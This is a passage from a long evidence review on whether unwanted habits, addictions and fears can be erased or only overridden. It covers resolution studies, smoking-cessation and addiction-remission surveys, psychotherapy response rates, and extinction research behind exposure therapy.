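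In a trial that John Piacentini and colleagues published in 2010, 126 children with Tourette's or another chronic tic disorder received ten weeks of either supportive therapy or a treatment based on habit reversal. Assessors who did not know which treatment each child had received judged that 53 per cent of the habit reversal group had clearly improved, compared with 19 per cent of the supportive therapy group. Six months later, 87 per cent of the improved children who returned for assessment were still benefiting.

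That is a good result, and it lasted much longer than the effects of the five-minute exercises against implicit bias. But the average tic score in the habit reversal group fell only from about 25 to 17 on a 50-point scale, so the typical child still had tics. Tics also have neurological causes and are not simply learned habits. The trial therefore shows that a competing response can control an unwanted movement, but it doesn't show what happens to a learned association.

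*Leveraging cognitive neuroscience for making and breaking real-world habits* (Buabang, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods of changing habits using a theory in which habits depend on the balance between a system that responds to cues and another that pursues goals. If this theory is right, a method can break a habit by strengthening the goal system without changing the cue system.

### Moving away from the cues

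A student who moves to a new university leaves many cues behind at once, such as the library café and the walk past the gym, without having to work out which ones mattered. This may be why moving can succeed where deliberately avoiding cues often fails. Wendy Wood and colleagues found in 2005 that when students transferred between universities, changes of setting disrupted habits such as exercising and reading the newspaper. In 2008, Bas Verplanken and colleagues reported that people's goals had little influence on their habits while they lived in the same place, but that people who moved house seemed freer to act on their goals.

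These studies compare people who changed their surroundings with people who didn't, without randomly assigning who moved. Someone who moved may also have new friends, a different budget or a longer journey to work. The meeting-room result in the popcorn experiment supports the same idea under more controlled conditions, but it covers only 15 minutes of behavior.

A change of setting disrupts good habits too, since a student who moves no longer encounters the cues that prompted them to go running. If moving works by removing cues, the person is only avoiding what triggers the old habit, which could return if they move back. Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam and stopped after coming home are the best-known possible example of a move ending a habit this way.

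### What happens to New Year's resolutions

Studies of New Year's resolutions follow people for longer than most habit experiments and include many kinds of people and goals. *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,062 people in Sweden for a year. In December, 55 per cent of those who replied considered themselves successful. The rate was 59 per cent for people who had resolved to start or do more of something and 47 per cent for those who had resolved to stop or avoid something.

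The goals to stop something are closer to removing an unwanted disposition, so the lower figure is more relevant here. The theory of cues and responses is a plausible explanation for the gap. Someone who resolves to eat fruit after dinner can practise a new response, whereas someone who resolves to give up chocolate can only hold back an old one.

But people chose their own goals, and the two kinds of goal differ in content as well as wording. Starting to exercise may be easier than giving up sweets. The researchers also encouraged one group in the trial to word their goals positively, make them specific and set interim targets. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, this group rated its success at 53 on average, compared with 56 for people who got no support and 62 for people who got some support without the advice on wording. Because the group received several pieces of advice together, this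 result doesn't show that positive wording is useless, but it gives no reason to think that rewording a goal makes it easier to achieve.

All of these figures are uncertain because they rely on self-report. Oscarsson and colleagues counted participants as successful if they rated themselves at 70 per cent or higher, and did not check whether their behaviour had changed. Someone who resolved to "take better care of myself" can easily decide that she has, while someone who promised to exercise twice a week knows when she has missed a session. This might be why people with more specific goals rated themselves lower. In addition, about 31 per cent of participants did not reply in December. If all of them had given up, the overall success rate would be 38 per cent rather than 55.

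Other studies give very different numbers. According to Oscarsson and colleagues, John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli followed 200 people who had made resolutions and found that 77 per cent were still keeping them after a week, 55 per cent after a month, 40 per cent after six months and 19 per cent after two years. In a later study by Norcross's group, 46 per cent of people with resolutions reported success at six months, compared with 4 per cent of people who wanted to change a similar problem but planned to do it later. The people who made resolutions were probably readier to change, so the resolution itself may explain only part of the difference.

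*Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach, 2025) began with 2,000 Americans, but only 577 were left at the last survey in November. Of these, 78 per cent said they were still pursuing their resolution, 10 per cent said they had achieved it and 12 per cent had given up. So about a quarter of the original 2,000 were known to be still trying or finished, and the outcome for most of the others is unknown. "Still pursuing" is also a generous standard, since it can include people who are trying to quit smoking but still smoke.

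### How to tell whether the old habit survives

None of the resolution studies can show whether old habits were erased or overridden, because they asked whether people had kept their resolutions, not whether the old cues still affected them. The best evidence that old habits survive comes from experiments on learning. Quinn and colleagues cite research by Mark Bouton suggesting that new learning often overrides an old association without deleting it, so the old response can return, as extinguished fears do. They therefore recommend suppressing a habit mainly to gain time to practise a better response, and warn that the habit may still come back.

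Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) found that people fell back on their habits, both good and bad, when their self-control was low, as we would expect if effort had been holding the bad habits in check. But these were habits people still had, not ones they had broken years earlier. Later replications have also cast doubt on the theory that self-control runs down with use.

Some evidence suggests that habits can also fade. Gardner and colleagues cite studies in which newly gained habit strength declined over time, so the associations behind habits are not necessarily permanent, although a habit practised for a few weeks may fade more easily than one practised for twenty years. They also note that outside the laboratory, people with a firm intention to do something else often act on it despite a strong habit. The old association may still survive in these cases, since a strong intention could override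 it without erasing it.

Better evidence would come from people who had a strong habit and have not acted on it for a year. Researchers could observe former nail-biters when they are tired and distracted at the desk where they used to bite their nails. If they reach for their mouths no more often than people who never had the habit, that would be some evidence of erasure, but a well-practised competing response might produce the same result. A more sensitive test is how fast the habit returns with practice. If former nail-biters relearn it faster than other people learn it for the first time, some of the old association has probably survived.

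It would be wrong to ask former nail-biters to start again, and if they relearned the habit quickly, that may be because they had always been quick to pick it up. The word-pair task avoids both problems. Researchers could randomly assign students to practise "knee–bend" or an unrelated pair, train everyone on "knee–bone" until they reliably gave that answer, and bring them back a year later to learn "knee–bend". If the students who had already practised "knee–bend" learned it no faster than the others, that would be good evidence that the old association was gone.

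## How often do people give up an addiction they want to be rid of?

Most attempts to give up an addiction fail, but most people who become addicted eventually stop, according to regular government surveys of smoking, drinking and drug use. Because of these surveys, addiction has better long-term records than nail-biting or implicit bias.

### Wanting to quit, trying and succeeding

A smoker can want to quit without trying, and try without succeeding. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, measured all three using a survey of 27,651 US adults in 2022. Each percentage has a slightly different denominator:

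| Measure | Who counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit | Smokers who want to stop completely | Current smokers | 67.7% |
| Tried in the past year | Smokers who stopped for more than a day in order to quit, plus everyone who quit during the year | Current smokers, plus everyone who quit during the year | 53.3% |
| Succeeded in the past year | People who quit during the year and had stayed off cigarettes for at least six months | Current smokers of at least two years' standing, plus everyone who quit during the year | 8.8% |

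Dividing 8.8 by 53.3 gives about one in six, but that isn't the success rate per attempt. Someone who tried four times in the year counts only once, and someone who quit two months before the interview can't yet count as a success. Attempts that lasted a day or less don't count. The answers are also self-reports that nobody checked with a breath or saliva test.

Groups of smokers who were about equally likely to want to quit succeeded at very different rates. Among smokers over 25 without a high school diploma, 64 per cent wanted to quit and 4 per cent succeeded. Among those with a graduate degree, 68 per cent wanted to quit and 17 per cent succeeded. Smokers aged 18 to 24 were less likely to want to quit than those aged 45 to 64 (57 against 70 per cent) but more likely to succeed (15 against 6 per cent). The estimates for the youngest group are imprecise.

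By 2021, 66.5 per cent of US adults who had ever smoked had quit, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Former smokers have outnumbered current smokers in the US since 2002. A success rate of only 8.8 per cent a year can produce these totals because people smoke for decades. If 8.8 per cent of the remaining smokers quit for good every year, about 67 per cent would have quit after twelve years (1 − 0.912¹²).

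Real smokers take longer than this, because some of those who quit each year relapse and the yearly rate is lower among older smokers. The 66.5 per cent also overstates how often smokers quit. It includes people who stopped only a week before the survey, and some who had little to give up, since anyone who has smoked 100 cigarettes counts as having smoked. Smokers who never quit also tend to die younger, so fewer of them survive to answer the survey.

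### Does it take thirty attempts?

The Ontario Tobacco Survey is a better source for individual attempts, because its researchers interviewed the same smokers about every six months for up to three years, beginning in 2005. They asked about every "serious" attempt, meaning a conscious attempt to stay off cigarettes for good. One analysis covered 1,277 smokers who had made 3,362 such attempts. Of those attempts, 170, or 5.1 per cent, led to a full year without smoking. About 13 per cent of the smokers achieved this.

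The researchers then estimated how many attempts an average smoker needs, under four sets of assumptions:

| Assumption | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| People who have quit remember all their earlier attempts | about 6 |
| Every attempt has the same 5.1% chance | 19.6 |
| The chance changes with each attempt made during the survey | 29.6 |
| The same, but adding attempts that people recalled from before the survey | 142 |

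The lowest estimate, six attempts, matches the five to seven that many practitioners believe it takes, while health organisations such as the American Cancer Society give figures between 8 and 14. Six is too low, because people forget old attempts and because it leaves out everyone who is still failing to quit. The highest estimate is too high, because the survey missed anyone who had quit easily before it began. The researchers preferred the third estimate, about 30. In their data, 11 per cent of first observed attempts succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of second attempts and a smaller share of later ones.

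The figure of 30 attempts is an average, raised by people who fail many times. Research that the Ontario team cites found that 40 to 52 per cent of former smokers had quit on their first serious attempt. The estimate also depends on smokers who made many attempts within a short period, who may not resemble people who try once a year. So 30 is a rough figure, but probably closer to the truth than six.

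If each attempt to quit had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, half of smokers would have quit by their fourteenth attempt, and about 79 per cent by their thirtieth (1 − 0.95³⁰).

But each smoker has much the same dependence, friends and money at every attempt, and differences between smokers reduce the total who quit. They also lower the success rate of later attempts. Suppose that a fifth of smokers have a 17 per cent chance of quitting each time and the rest have a 2 per cent chance. First attempts still succeed 5 per cent of the time. By the eleventh attempt, most of the first group have quit, and the success rate among those still trying has fallen to 2.7 per cent, although no smoker's own chance has changed. After thirty attempts about 56 per cent have quit, compared with 79 per cent if everyone had a 5 per cent chance each time. A falling success rate therefore doesn't show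 that failure is discouraging or that the addiction is getting stronger, although either could also be true.

It is unclear whether smokers who fail to quit do better if they wait before trying again. *If at first you don't succeed, when should you try again?* (Jackson, West and Brown, 2020) studied 823 smokers who had made another attempt after failing. The new attempt succeeded for 13.8 per cent of those who waited less than three months, 17.5 per cent of those who waited three to six months, and 19.0 per cent of those who waited six to twelve. The differences could be due to chance, but the results are also consistent with a real benefit from waiting.

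### What medication and counselling add

Most people who try to stop smoking use no proven aid. Among the Americans in VanFrank's survey who had recently tried to quit or had quit, 36.3 per cent used medication, 7.3 per cent used counselling and 5.3 per cent used both. The most common aids were nicotine patches, gum and lozenges, followed by the prescription drugs varenicline and bupropion. The CDC says medication and counselling together give the best chance of success, and that even three minutes of advice from a doctor helps.

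In trials of two drugs, about 11 more smokers in every hundred quit with each drug than with a placebo, but at least three quarters of those who took either drug were still smoking after at least six months. *Do Placebo Response Rates from Cessation Trials Inform on Strength of Addictions?* collects these results from reviews published from 2004 to 2007 by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. Of the smokers who took nortriptyline, an antidepressant, 20.8 per cent were abstinent, compared with 9.9 per cent of those who took a placebo. For clonidine, a blood pressure drug, the figures were 25 and 14.4 per cent.

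The placebo figures do not measure how often people quit without help. People in trials have volunteered for help, and the placebo groups often received behavioural therapy, which may be one reason they did better than the smokers in Ontario. Trials also tend to follow people for only six or twelve months.

Nicotine patches ease withdrawal by supplying nicotine while the person gets used to living without cigarettes. They don't directly weaken the link between drinking coffee and wanting to smoke. A patch makes the habit easier to override, but any erasure has to come later, from drinking coffee many times without smoking.

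### Do other addictions last as long?

The largest source on other drugs is the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC), in which researchers interviewed 43,093 US adults in 2001 and 2002. They counted someone as having been dependent on a drug if he had shown at least three of seven signs within a year. The signs include needing larger doses, having withdrawal symptoms and failing to cut down. They counted him as in remission if he had shown no more than two of the seven signs in the past year.

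Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of remission from lifetime nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, or cocaine*, used people's memories of when their dependence began and ended to estimate how many would eventually remit. The psychologist Gene Heyman reanalysed their data in a review, *Quitting Drugs* (2013). The table gives his figures for ten years after dependence began and Lopez-Quintero and colleagues' figures for the rest:

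| Drug | In remission after 10 years | Time until half had remitted | Lifetime estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 20% | 26 years | 84% |
| Alcohol | 40% | 14 years | 91% |
| Cannabis | 69% | 6 years | 97% |
| Cocaine | 79% | 5 years | 99% |

The two legal drugs are the hardest to give up. Most people who become dependent on an illegal drug do so at around 20, so on these figures most have stopped, or at least cut down, by 30. A similar analysis of the survey found that half of people with a disorder involving sedatives, tranquillisers, opioids or stimulants were in remission within about five years.

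Individual attempts succeed at much lower rates than these totals. Rajita Sinha reported in 2011 that fewer than 35 per cent of people with an opioid or alcohol problem were doing well a year after an attempt to recover.

Heyman found that the share of people in remission Y years after dependence began closely fits the formula A(1 − e^(−rY)), where A is the share who will ever remit and r is roughly the fraction of the remaining addicts who stop each year. For alcohol, A is 0.95 and r is 0.05, so after 16 years the share is 0.95 × (1 − e^(−0.8)), or about 52 per cent. The value of r is 0.17 for cocaine but only 0.024 for cigarettes.

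Heyman's yearly rate of 2.4 per cent for cigarettes and the 8.8 per cent that VanFrank and colleagues found measure different things. VanFrank and colleagues counted all smokers, not just dependent ones, and included anyone who had recently stayed off cigarettes for six months. Heyman's figure leaves out people who had quit and then become dependent again before their interview. Much of the gap may therefore consist of quits that did not last.

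Heyman thinks the good fit shows that addicts are a single population, whose chance of stopping in the next year is the same after two years of dependence as after twenty. This is surprising, because if some people find it much easier to stop than others, they should stop first and the yearly rate should then fall, as in the example of the two kinds of smoker. Addicts may be that similar. Or they may differ, but each person's chances improve with age, a job and a family, which roughly cancels out the effect of the easier cases stopping first. The curve fits both explanations.

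### What counts as remission?

The remission figures depend heavily on the definition. A national survey from the early 1980s counted people as in remission only if they had no symptoms, and it combined dependence with less serious drug abuse. By that standard, 57 per cent had remitted, compared with about 80 per cent in three later surveys. Heyman argues that we should expect this gap if the interviewers applied their rules properly. The looser definition in the later surveys also means that some of the people counted as in remission still had one or two signs of addiction.

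*Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* (Dawson, Grant and colleagues, 2006) gives a more detailed breakdown for 4,422 NESARC participants who had been dependent on alcohol more than a year before the survey. In the year before the survey, 25.0 per cent were still dependent, 27.3 per cent had some symptoms, 11.8 per cent had no symptoms but drank enough to risk relapse, 17.7 per cent drank at low-risk levels and 18.2 per cent did not drink. The recovery rate is therefore 75 per cent if recovery means no longer being dependent, 36 per cent if it means abstaining or drinking at low-risk levels, and 18 per cent if it means abstaining.

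These rates don't quite measure how often people succeed in removing an addiction they reject, because the surveys don't report separate results for people who wanted to stop. Only one of the seven signs of dependence involves wanting or trying to cut down, so someone could qualify as dependent while being content with the addiction, like Frankfurt's willing addict, and later stop because he was broke or on probation. People who wanted to stop might succeed more or less often than people like him.

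### Stopping with and without treatment

Only about a quarter of the people in Dawson's analysis had ever received treatment for their drinking. Of those, 28 per cent were still dependent and 35 per cent were abstinent, compared with 24 per cent and 12 per cent of those who had never been treated. The remaining 64 per cent of the untreated group were drinking without being dependent. The Recovery Research Institute's *1 in 10 Americans report having resolved a significant substance use problem* notes that most people with a substance use disorder recover without formal treatment, and that those who seek it are typically the most severely affected. Dawson's figures therefore don't show that treatment is useless.

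John Kelly and colleagues asked a national sample of US adults whether they used to have a problem with alcohol or drugs but no longer did. More than 9 per cent said yes, and almost half of these had resolved it without any help, even from a self-help group, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Study Finds Almost Half of Those Who Report Resolving a Problem* (2017). The question is useful here because it picks out people who saw their drinking or drug use as a problem. But it leaves out everyone who tried to stop and failed, so although the survey shows how people succeeded, it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

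Most American soldiers who became dependent on heroin or other opiates in Vietnam recovered without treatment. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues followed them after they came home. Heyman's review of the results reports that 95 per cent were in remission after one year, 88 per cent after three years and 96 per cent after 24 years. The researchers confirmed the men's reports with urine or hair tests. Only 6 per cent had been in treatment, and nearly 70 per cent of these relapsed within a year, compared with fewer than 12 per cent of the others. The treated men probably had more severe problems to begin with.

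Some critics replied that the soldiers were never really addicted. Heyman objects that if recovery proves someone was not an addict, no evidence could show that addicts recover, and the men met the diagnostic criteria.

It is harder to say why they stopped. Coming home took them away from the places and people they associated with heroin, which fits the evidence that moving disrupts habits. But it also took them away from the war and an easy supply of the drug at the same time, and no comparable group stayed in Vietnam. The men were also unusual because they became addicted somewhere they could leave for good, whereas most smokers still live and work where they started smoking.

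### Is addiction a chronic disease?

Many doctors and officials describe addiction as a chronic, relapsing disease. The addiction researchers Charles O'Brien and Thomas McLellan wrote in 1996 that it belongs with disorders that need long-term or lifelong treatment. On this view, an addict is never cured but can stay off drugs with continuing care, as someone with asthma can breathe well with an inhaler. VanFrank and colleagues likewise call tobacco dependence a chronic, relapsing condition.

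In *Addiction and Choice* (2013), Heyman argues that most addicts quit, usually without professional help, and for the ordinary reasons behind any big decision, such as money, fear of arrest and the respect of their children. He accepts that drugs change the brain and that genes affect the risk of addiction, but points out that brain changes and genes also affect voluntary behaviour. In his account, addicts keep choosing the drug because it is the best option at that moment, even though the habit as a whole leaves them worse off. They stop when their options change or when they start to compare life as a user with life without the drug.

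Heyman partly attributes the popularity of the disease view to where researchers found their subjects. Until the mid-1970s almost all the subjects had been in treatment, often in prison hospitals, and many had long arrest records and no steady work. The psychologist Stanley Schachter made a related argument about smoking and obesity in 1982. He argued that therapists and clinic-based researchers don't see people who solve a problem on their own, because those people never go to a clinic.

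The distortion can be large even if clinics take patients at random. Suppose that 100 people in a town become addicted every year, of whom 80 stop after one year and 20 after twenty years. At any time the town has 80 short-term addicts and 400 long-term ones (20 × 20). Five out of six patients in its clinic will be long-term addicts, although four out of five people who become addicted stop after a year. The real bias is probably stronger, since people with severe problems are more likely to go to a clinic. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism says that recovery rates are lower in clinical samples because the patients have more severe problems and because the samples leave out people who recovered by themselves.

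Household surveys have the opposite bias, because they miss addicts who are dead, in prison or hard to find. Heyman calculates that if the surveys missed one addict for every four they found, and none of the missing had stopped, the remission rate would fall from 80 per cent to 64 per cent (80 out of 125). For it to fall to 20 per cent, the surveys would have to have missed three addicts for every one they found, or almost 20 million people, none of whom had stopped.

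That seems a good answer for illegal drugs, but long-term evidence on alcohol is less encouraging. *Remission from Alcohol Use Disorder among Males in the Lundby Cohort* covers 312 Swedish men with an alcohol problem between 1947 and 1997. Of these, 64 (21 per cent) achieved remission, and the rate was 16 per cent among those who had been dependent. More than half of the 312 died during the study, so a survey at the end would have missed them. But even if all 64 men in remission were among the 147 survivors the researchers could trace, the rate among those survivors would be only 44 per cent. The definition of remission, the severity of the men's drinking and the period studied could all help explain why these figures differ from the American ones.

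The two sides are partly describing different people. Addiction that lasts for years with repeated relapses is common among patients but unusual among all the people who have ever been dependent on cocaine. For cigarettes, "chronic" seems a fair description of the typical case, since half of dependent smokers take 26 years or more to stop. Heyman's evidence that most people stop is strong, but it doesn't settle whether addiction is a disease, because people recover from many diseases. The reasons people quit don't settle it either, because people with diabetes also manage better when they have money, education and a supportive family.

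### Is abstinence erasure?

A person in remission might have lost the tendency to take the drug, or might be resisting it or avoiding its cues. The national surveys can't distinguish these outcomes, because the seven signs of dependence did not include craving. Heyman proposes a stricter test based on Frankfurt's account of free will. Addicts pass it if they do not want to desire drugs and manage to stop craving them. Passing would be much closer to erasing the tendency than abstinence is, although someone who feels no craving at home might still feel it in a bar where he used to drink.

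Late relapse suggests that many people who quit smoking still have the disposition to smoke. The Ontario researchers cite an estimate that more than 37 per cent of smokers who go a year without cigarettes later relapse. If that rate applied to their own survey, the share of attempts that led to lasting success would fall from 5.1 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. Some of these people may have lost the disposition and then acquired it again, but a year of abstinence is not good evidence that it is gone.

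Former alcoholics who drink moderately may be better examples of an erased addiction than those who abstain. An abstainer has not tested what would happen after one glass of wine. Someone who regularly stops after one glass has faced the strongest cue without returning to his old pattern, so either the tendency has weakened or he controls it very well. Among people who were never treated, moderate drinking is more common than abstinence. Not all of those who still drink do so moderately, however. The Recovery Research Institute reports that 32 per cent of people who considered themselves in recovery from a substance use problem had binged on alcohol in the past month.

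Dawson and colleagues found that people whose dependence had been more severe were more likely to recover by abstaining and less likely to recover while still drinking. Perhaps only weak tendencies fade enough for a person to drink safely, and people with strong ones have to abstain. Or people with severe dependence may abstain because treatment programmes tell them to, in which case some of them could have learned to drink moderately.

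## How much does psychotherapy remove, and why do symptoms return?

Hardly anyone who sees a therapist about a fear of spiders, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or recurring depression wants to keep the condition, whereas some drinkers are content to drink. In trials, about a third to two fifths of people treated for these conditions lose at least half of their symptoms by the end of therapy. Some get worse again later, and laboratory research on fear suggests that this happens because therapy teaches a new response but leaves the old one in memory.

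### How many patients improve?

In 2024 the psychologist Pim Cuijpers and colleagues combined 441 trials of psychotherapy for eight disorders, with 33,881 patients. They counted a patient as responding if her symptoms fell by at least half, and counted everyone who dropped out as not responding. The Mental Elf's *Just how good are different psychotherapies for common mental health problems?* gives their results, including these:

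| Disorder | Responded after therapy | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 4.8 |
| OCD | 38% | 2.4 |
| Specific phobia (such as a fear of spiders or flying) | 32% | 4.6 |

The number needed to treat is how many people must have therapy for one more to respond than would have in a control group. If 48 people with depression have therapy, about ten of them respond because of it.

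The two columns aren't consistent enough to calculate a response rate for the control groups. For OCD, one extra responder for every 2.4 patients would mean 42 extra responders per hundred, which is more than the 38 who responded. For depression, trials provide a direct comparison: about 41 per cent of people respond within about two months of starting therapy, compared with about 17 per cent of people who receive only their usual care. So roughly two in five of those who respond to therapy would probably have responded without it.

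Cuijpers and colleagues estimated response rates from each trial's averages and standard deviations instead of counting responders. In an invented example, depression scores average 24 before therapy and 14 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 8. A patient who starts at 24 has to reach 12 to halve her symptoms, which counts as a response. If the final scores follow a bell curve, about 40 per cent of them are below 12, and that is the estimated response rate. Most patients therefore don't respond, even though the average score falls by ten points.

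This helps explain why phobias have one of the lowest response rates but one of the largest average effects. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, 2025) combined 375 trials of cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), a family of treatments in which patients test their fearful or gloomy beliefs and practise new ways of acting. The effect size was above 1.0 for specific phobias and between 0.5 and 1.0 for depression and OCD. At an effect size of 1.0, about 84 per cent of treated people have milder symptoms than the average untreated person, but many of them can still have more than half the fear they started with.

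Effects were large when the control group was on a waiting list, and more modest when it received its usual care. Trials on anxiety disorders and OCD mostly used waiting lists, and people on a waiting list may put off other attempts to get better, which would make the therapy look more effective. Leichsenring, Steinert and colleagues (2022), in *The efficacy of psychotherapies and pharmacotherapies for mental disorders in adults*, warn that weak control groups and unpublished failures may have led researchers to overestimate the benefits of treatment. The share of trials in the 2024 analysis with a low risk of bias was highest for depression, at only 39.5 per cent.

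### Response, remission and relapse

Someone whose symptoms have halved can still be ill. Remission is a stricter standard, because symptoms must fall below a fixed level, however severe they were at first. About a third of people who have therapy for depression reach remission.

The gap between the two standards can be much wider than that. *Does High-Intensity Exercise Combined with Exposure Sessions Improve Treatment Outcomes* reports a trial of 97 OCD inpatients, who all had exposure therapy along with either high- or low-intensity exercise. Response meant a fall of at least 35 per cent on a symptom scale from 0 to 40, and remission meant a score of 12 or less, so a patient who went from 30 to 19 had responded but was not in remission. When the patients left hospital, 73 per cent had responded and only 20 per cent were in remission.

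Six months later, 61 per cent of the 76 patients the researchers could assess met the standard for response, and 29 per cent were in remission. Some patients may have worsened while others kept improving, or the 21 patients who weren't assessed may have differed from the rest. The trial had no untreated group, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from therapy.

Jeffrey Vittengl and colleagues estimated in 2007 that, among people whose depression had responded to cognitive therapy, 29 per cent relapsed within a year of finishing it and 54 per cent within two years. If the two-year figure applied to the 42 per cent who respond, only about 19 of every 100 people who start therapy would respond and then go two years without a relapse. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of patients.

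Depression returns more often after antidepressants than after psychotherapy. *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression*, a meta-analysis, puts the risk of relapse or recurrence after psychotherapy at 0.58 times the risk after drugs alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.89). If 50 of 100 people relapsed after taking drugs, about 29 would relapse after psychotherapy. Combining the two treatments was not clearly better than psychotherapy alone. Psychotherapy plausibly has this advantage because patients keep some of what they learned after the sessions stop.

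Good long-term figures for phobias and OCD are harder to find. Jacoby (2016) observed that most research on treating OCD had compared patients before and after therapy, and that fewer studies had examined how to keep them well.

People can also try again, as smokers do. Metapsy's *Does psychotherapy work?*, a summary by Cuijpers for patients, says that most people who receive mental health treatment eventually get better, but often not after the first treatment. The evidence on second treatments is limited but encouraging. *CBT and pharmacotherapy after nonresponse for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders in youth* pooled three studies of young people with anxiety disorders who had CBT after an earlier treatment had failed. At follow-up, 67 per cent were in remission, although some might have grown out of their anxiety without a second treatment.

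### What happens in exposure therapy

Exposure therapy, in which a person repeatedly approaches what she fears, is the main psychological treatment for phobias. Suppose a dog bit Leila when she was six, and she has been frightened of dogs ever since. In the traditional version, she and her therapist list the situations she fears, from seeing a dog across a park to stroking one. She starts with an easy situation, stays in it until her fear subsides, and repeats it until it hardly bothers her. Then she moves on to the next.

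Patients with OCD do something similar but must also refrain from their rituals. A man who fears germs might touch a dustbin and then not wash his hands.

Extinction is the laboratory version of exposure. A researcher plays a tone to a rat and gives it a mild shock each time, until the tone alone makes the rat freeze. The tone corresponds to the dog, and the shock to the bite. The researcher then plays the tone many times without the shock, and the freezing gradually stops.

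For a long time, influential theories implied that extinction reverses the original learning. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of how animals learn associations, V is how strongly the animal expects the shock. After each tone, V changes by a × (λ − V), where a is the speed of learning and λ is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it did not. Suppose V has reached 1 and a is 0.2. V falls to 0.8 after one tone without a shock, to about 0.11 (0.8¹⁰) after ten, and close to zero after thirty. Nothing in the model then distinguishes this rat from one that never learned the fear.

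Extinction does not erase a learned fear. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains that psychologists now widely reject the idea that extinction is unlearning, because fear that has disappeared can return without any new pairing of tone and shock.

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) argues that the animal instead keeps the tone's first meaning, "shock is coming", and learns a second, "no shock is coming". The context, which includes the place, the time, and whether the animal is on a drug, determines which meaning it retrieves. The second meaning depends more on context, so fear learned in one place tends to carry over to other places, while safety learned in one place tends not to.

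### Four ways for a fear to return

Spontaneous recovery is the return of a fear as time passes. *Maximizing Exposure Therapy* (Craske, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who loses most of his fear of flying during treatment and then does not fly for a long time. His fear may be back the next time he boards a plane. Bouton suggests that time itself works as a context, so what the person learned in treatment is tied to a period that has ended. In his laboratory, an animal's first response after a delay could be as strong as it was at the end of the original training.

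Renewal happens when the context changes after extinction. Bouton describes an experiment by Hans Crombag and Yavin Shaham, who trained rats for ten sessions to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine. For the next twenty sessions the lever delivered nothing, and the rats stopped pressing it. Some rats had these sessions in the original chamber and others in a different one. When all of them went back to the original chamber, where the lever still delivered nothing, the rats from the other chamber pressed it about as often as they had at the start of extinction.

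Someone who gives up a drug in a clinic and then goes home is in a similar position to those rats. The soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam were in a different position because they never went back to where they had learned the habit.

More extinction training doesn't reliably prevent renewal. In one set of rat experiments, fear came back as strongly after 100 tones without a shock as after 20, and other researchers have seen renewal after more than 160. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have found renewal in pigeons, rodents and people.

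In reinstatement, a fear returns after the harm occurs again without the signal that used to predict it. A rat that has stopped fearing the tone receives a few shocks without it, and the next day the rat freezes at the tone again. Craske and colleagues suggest that a person who has overcome a fear of asking questions in meetings might find it returning after a rejection somewhere else, or even after a car accident. The car accident example goes beyond the laboratory findings. In most of Bouton's experiments, the fear returned only if the rats had received the shocks in the place where he then tested the tone, because they had come to expect shocks there.

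Fear can also return because the tone and the shock occur together again. Rabbits relearn an extinguished eye-blink response faster than other rabbits learn it for the first time, which suggests that they still have the original association. But relearning is sometimes slower than first learning, even when other tests show that the original association survives. Slow relearning would therefore not be good evidence that an old habit was gone, which weakens the relearning test described earlier.

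Practising a replacement response does not remove the old one either. In another experiment, rats learned that a tone meant a shock and then that it meant food. They stopped fearing the tone, but the fear returned after a few more shocks. A nail-biter who has learned to clench her fists may likewise still have both responses to the same cue.

These experiments are strong evidence that extinction leaves at least part of the original learning in place, but they don't show that all of it survives. Extinction might both weaken a fear and build a competing memory. Most of the detailed evidence comes from animals and from short training, whereas Leila may have avoided dogs for thirty years. But Craske and colleagues cite several studies in which fearful people, after exposure, showed more fear in a new setting than in the one where they had practised.

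### Teaching the second memory better

Michelle Craske assumes in her version of exposure therapy that the first memory survives, and she aims to make the second memory stronger and easier to retrieve. She and her colleagues call this approach inhibitory learning.

The biggest practical change is that the patient no longer waits for her fear to fall. Craske and colleagues cite studies in which the amount of fear left at the end of an exposure did not predict how afraid people were at follow-up. Leila's therapist would therefore begin by asking what she expects to happen. "The dog will bite me if I stand next to it for ten minutes" is a useful answer because she can test it. "I will be frightened" is not, because fear is not the harm she is afraid of. She then stands next to the dog for ten minutes however she feels, and afterwards says what happened and how much it surprised her.

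The therapist also doesn't reassure her beforehand that dogs rarely bite, though a traditional cognitive therapist might. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, learning is fastest when the gap between λ and V is largest. Craske and colleagues accept that part of the model but reject its prediction of erasure. They argue that reassurance narrows the gap before the exposure begins.

Other changes are meant to prevent particular kinds of relapse. Patients practise in several places and without the therapist, to make renewal less likely. After facing two feared things separately, they face them together. Someone with panic disorder might drink coffee, which makes her heart race, and then go to a crowded shopping centre. Therapists may also let the feared event happen occasionally. Bouton's group found that when one in eight extinction trials still ended in food, animals gave up the response less completely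 but were slower to take it up again.

A patient can also carry a reminder of the treatment. In *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal* (2025), Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa found that a cue from the extinction phase reduced renewal among students who had learned and then unlearned a prediction on a computer. *Optimizing exposure therapy with an inhibitory retrieval approach and the OptEx Nexus* (2022), an update by Craske's group, puts more emphasis on using reminders to retrieve what was learned in treatment, and lists testing expectations as a fundamental strategy.

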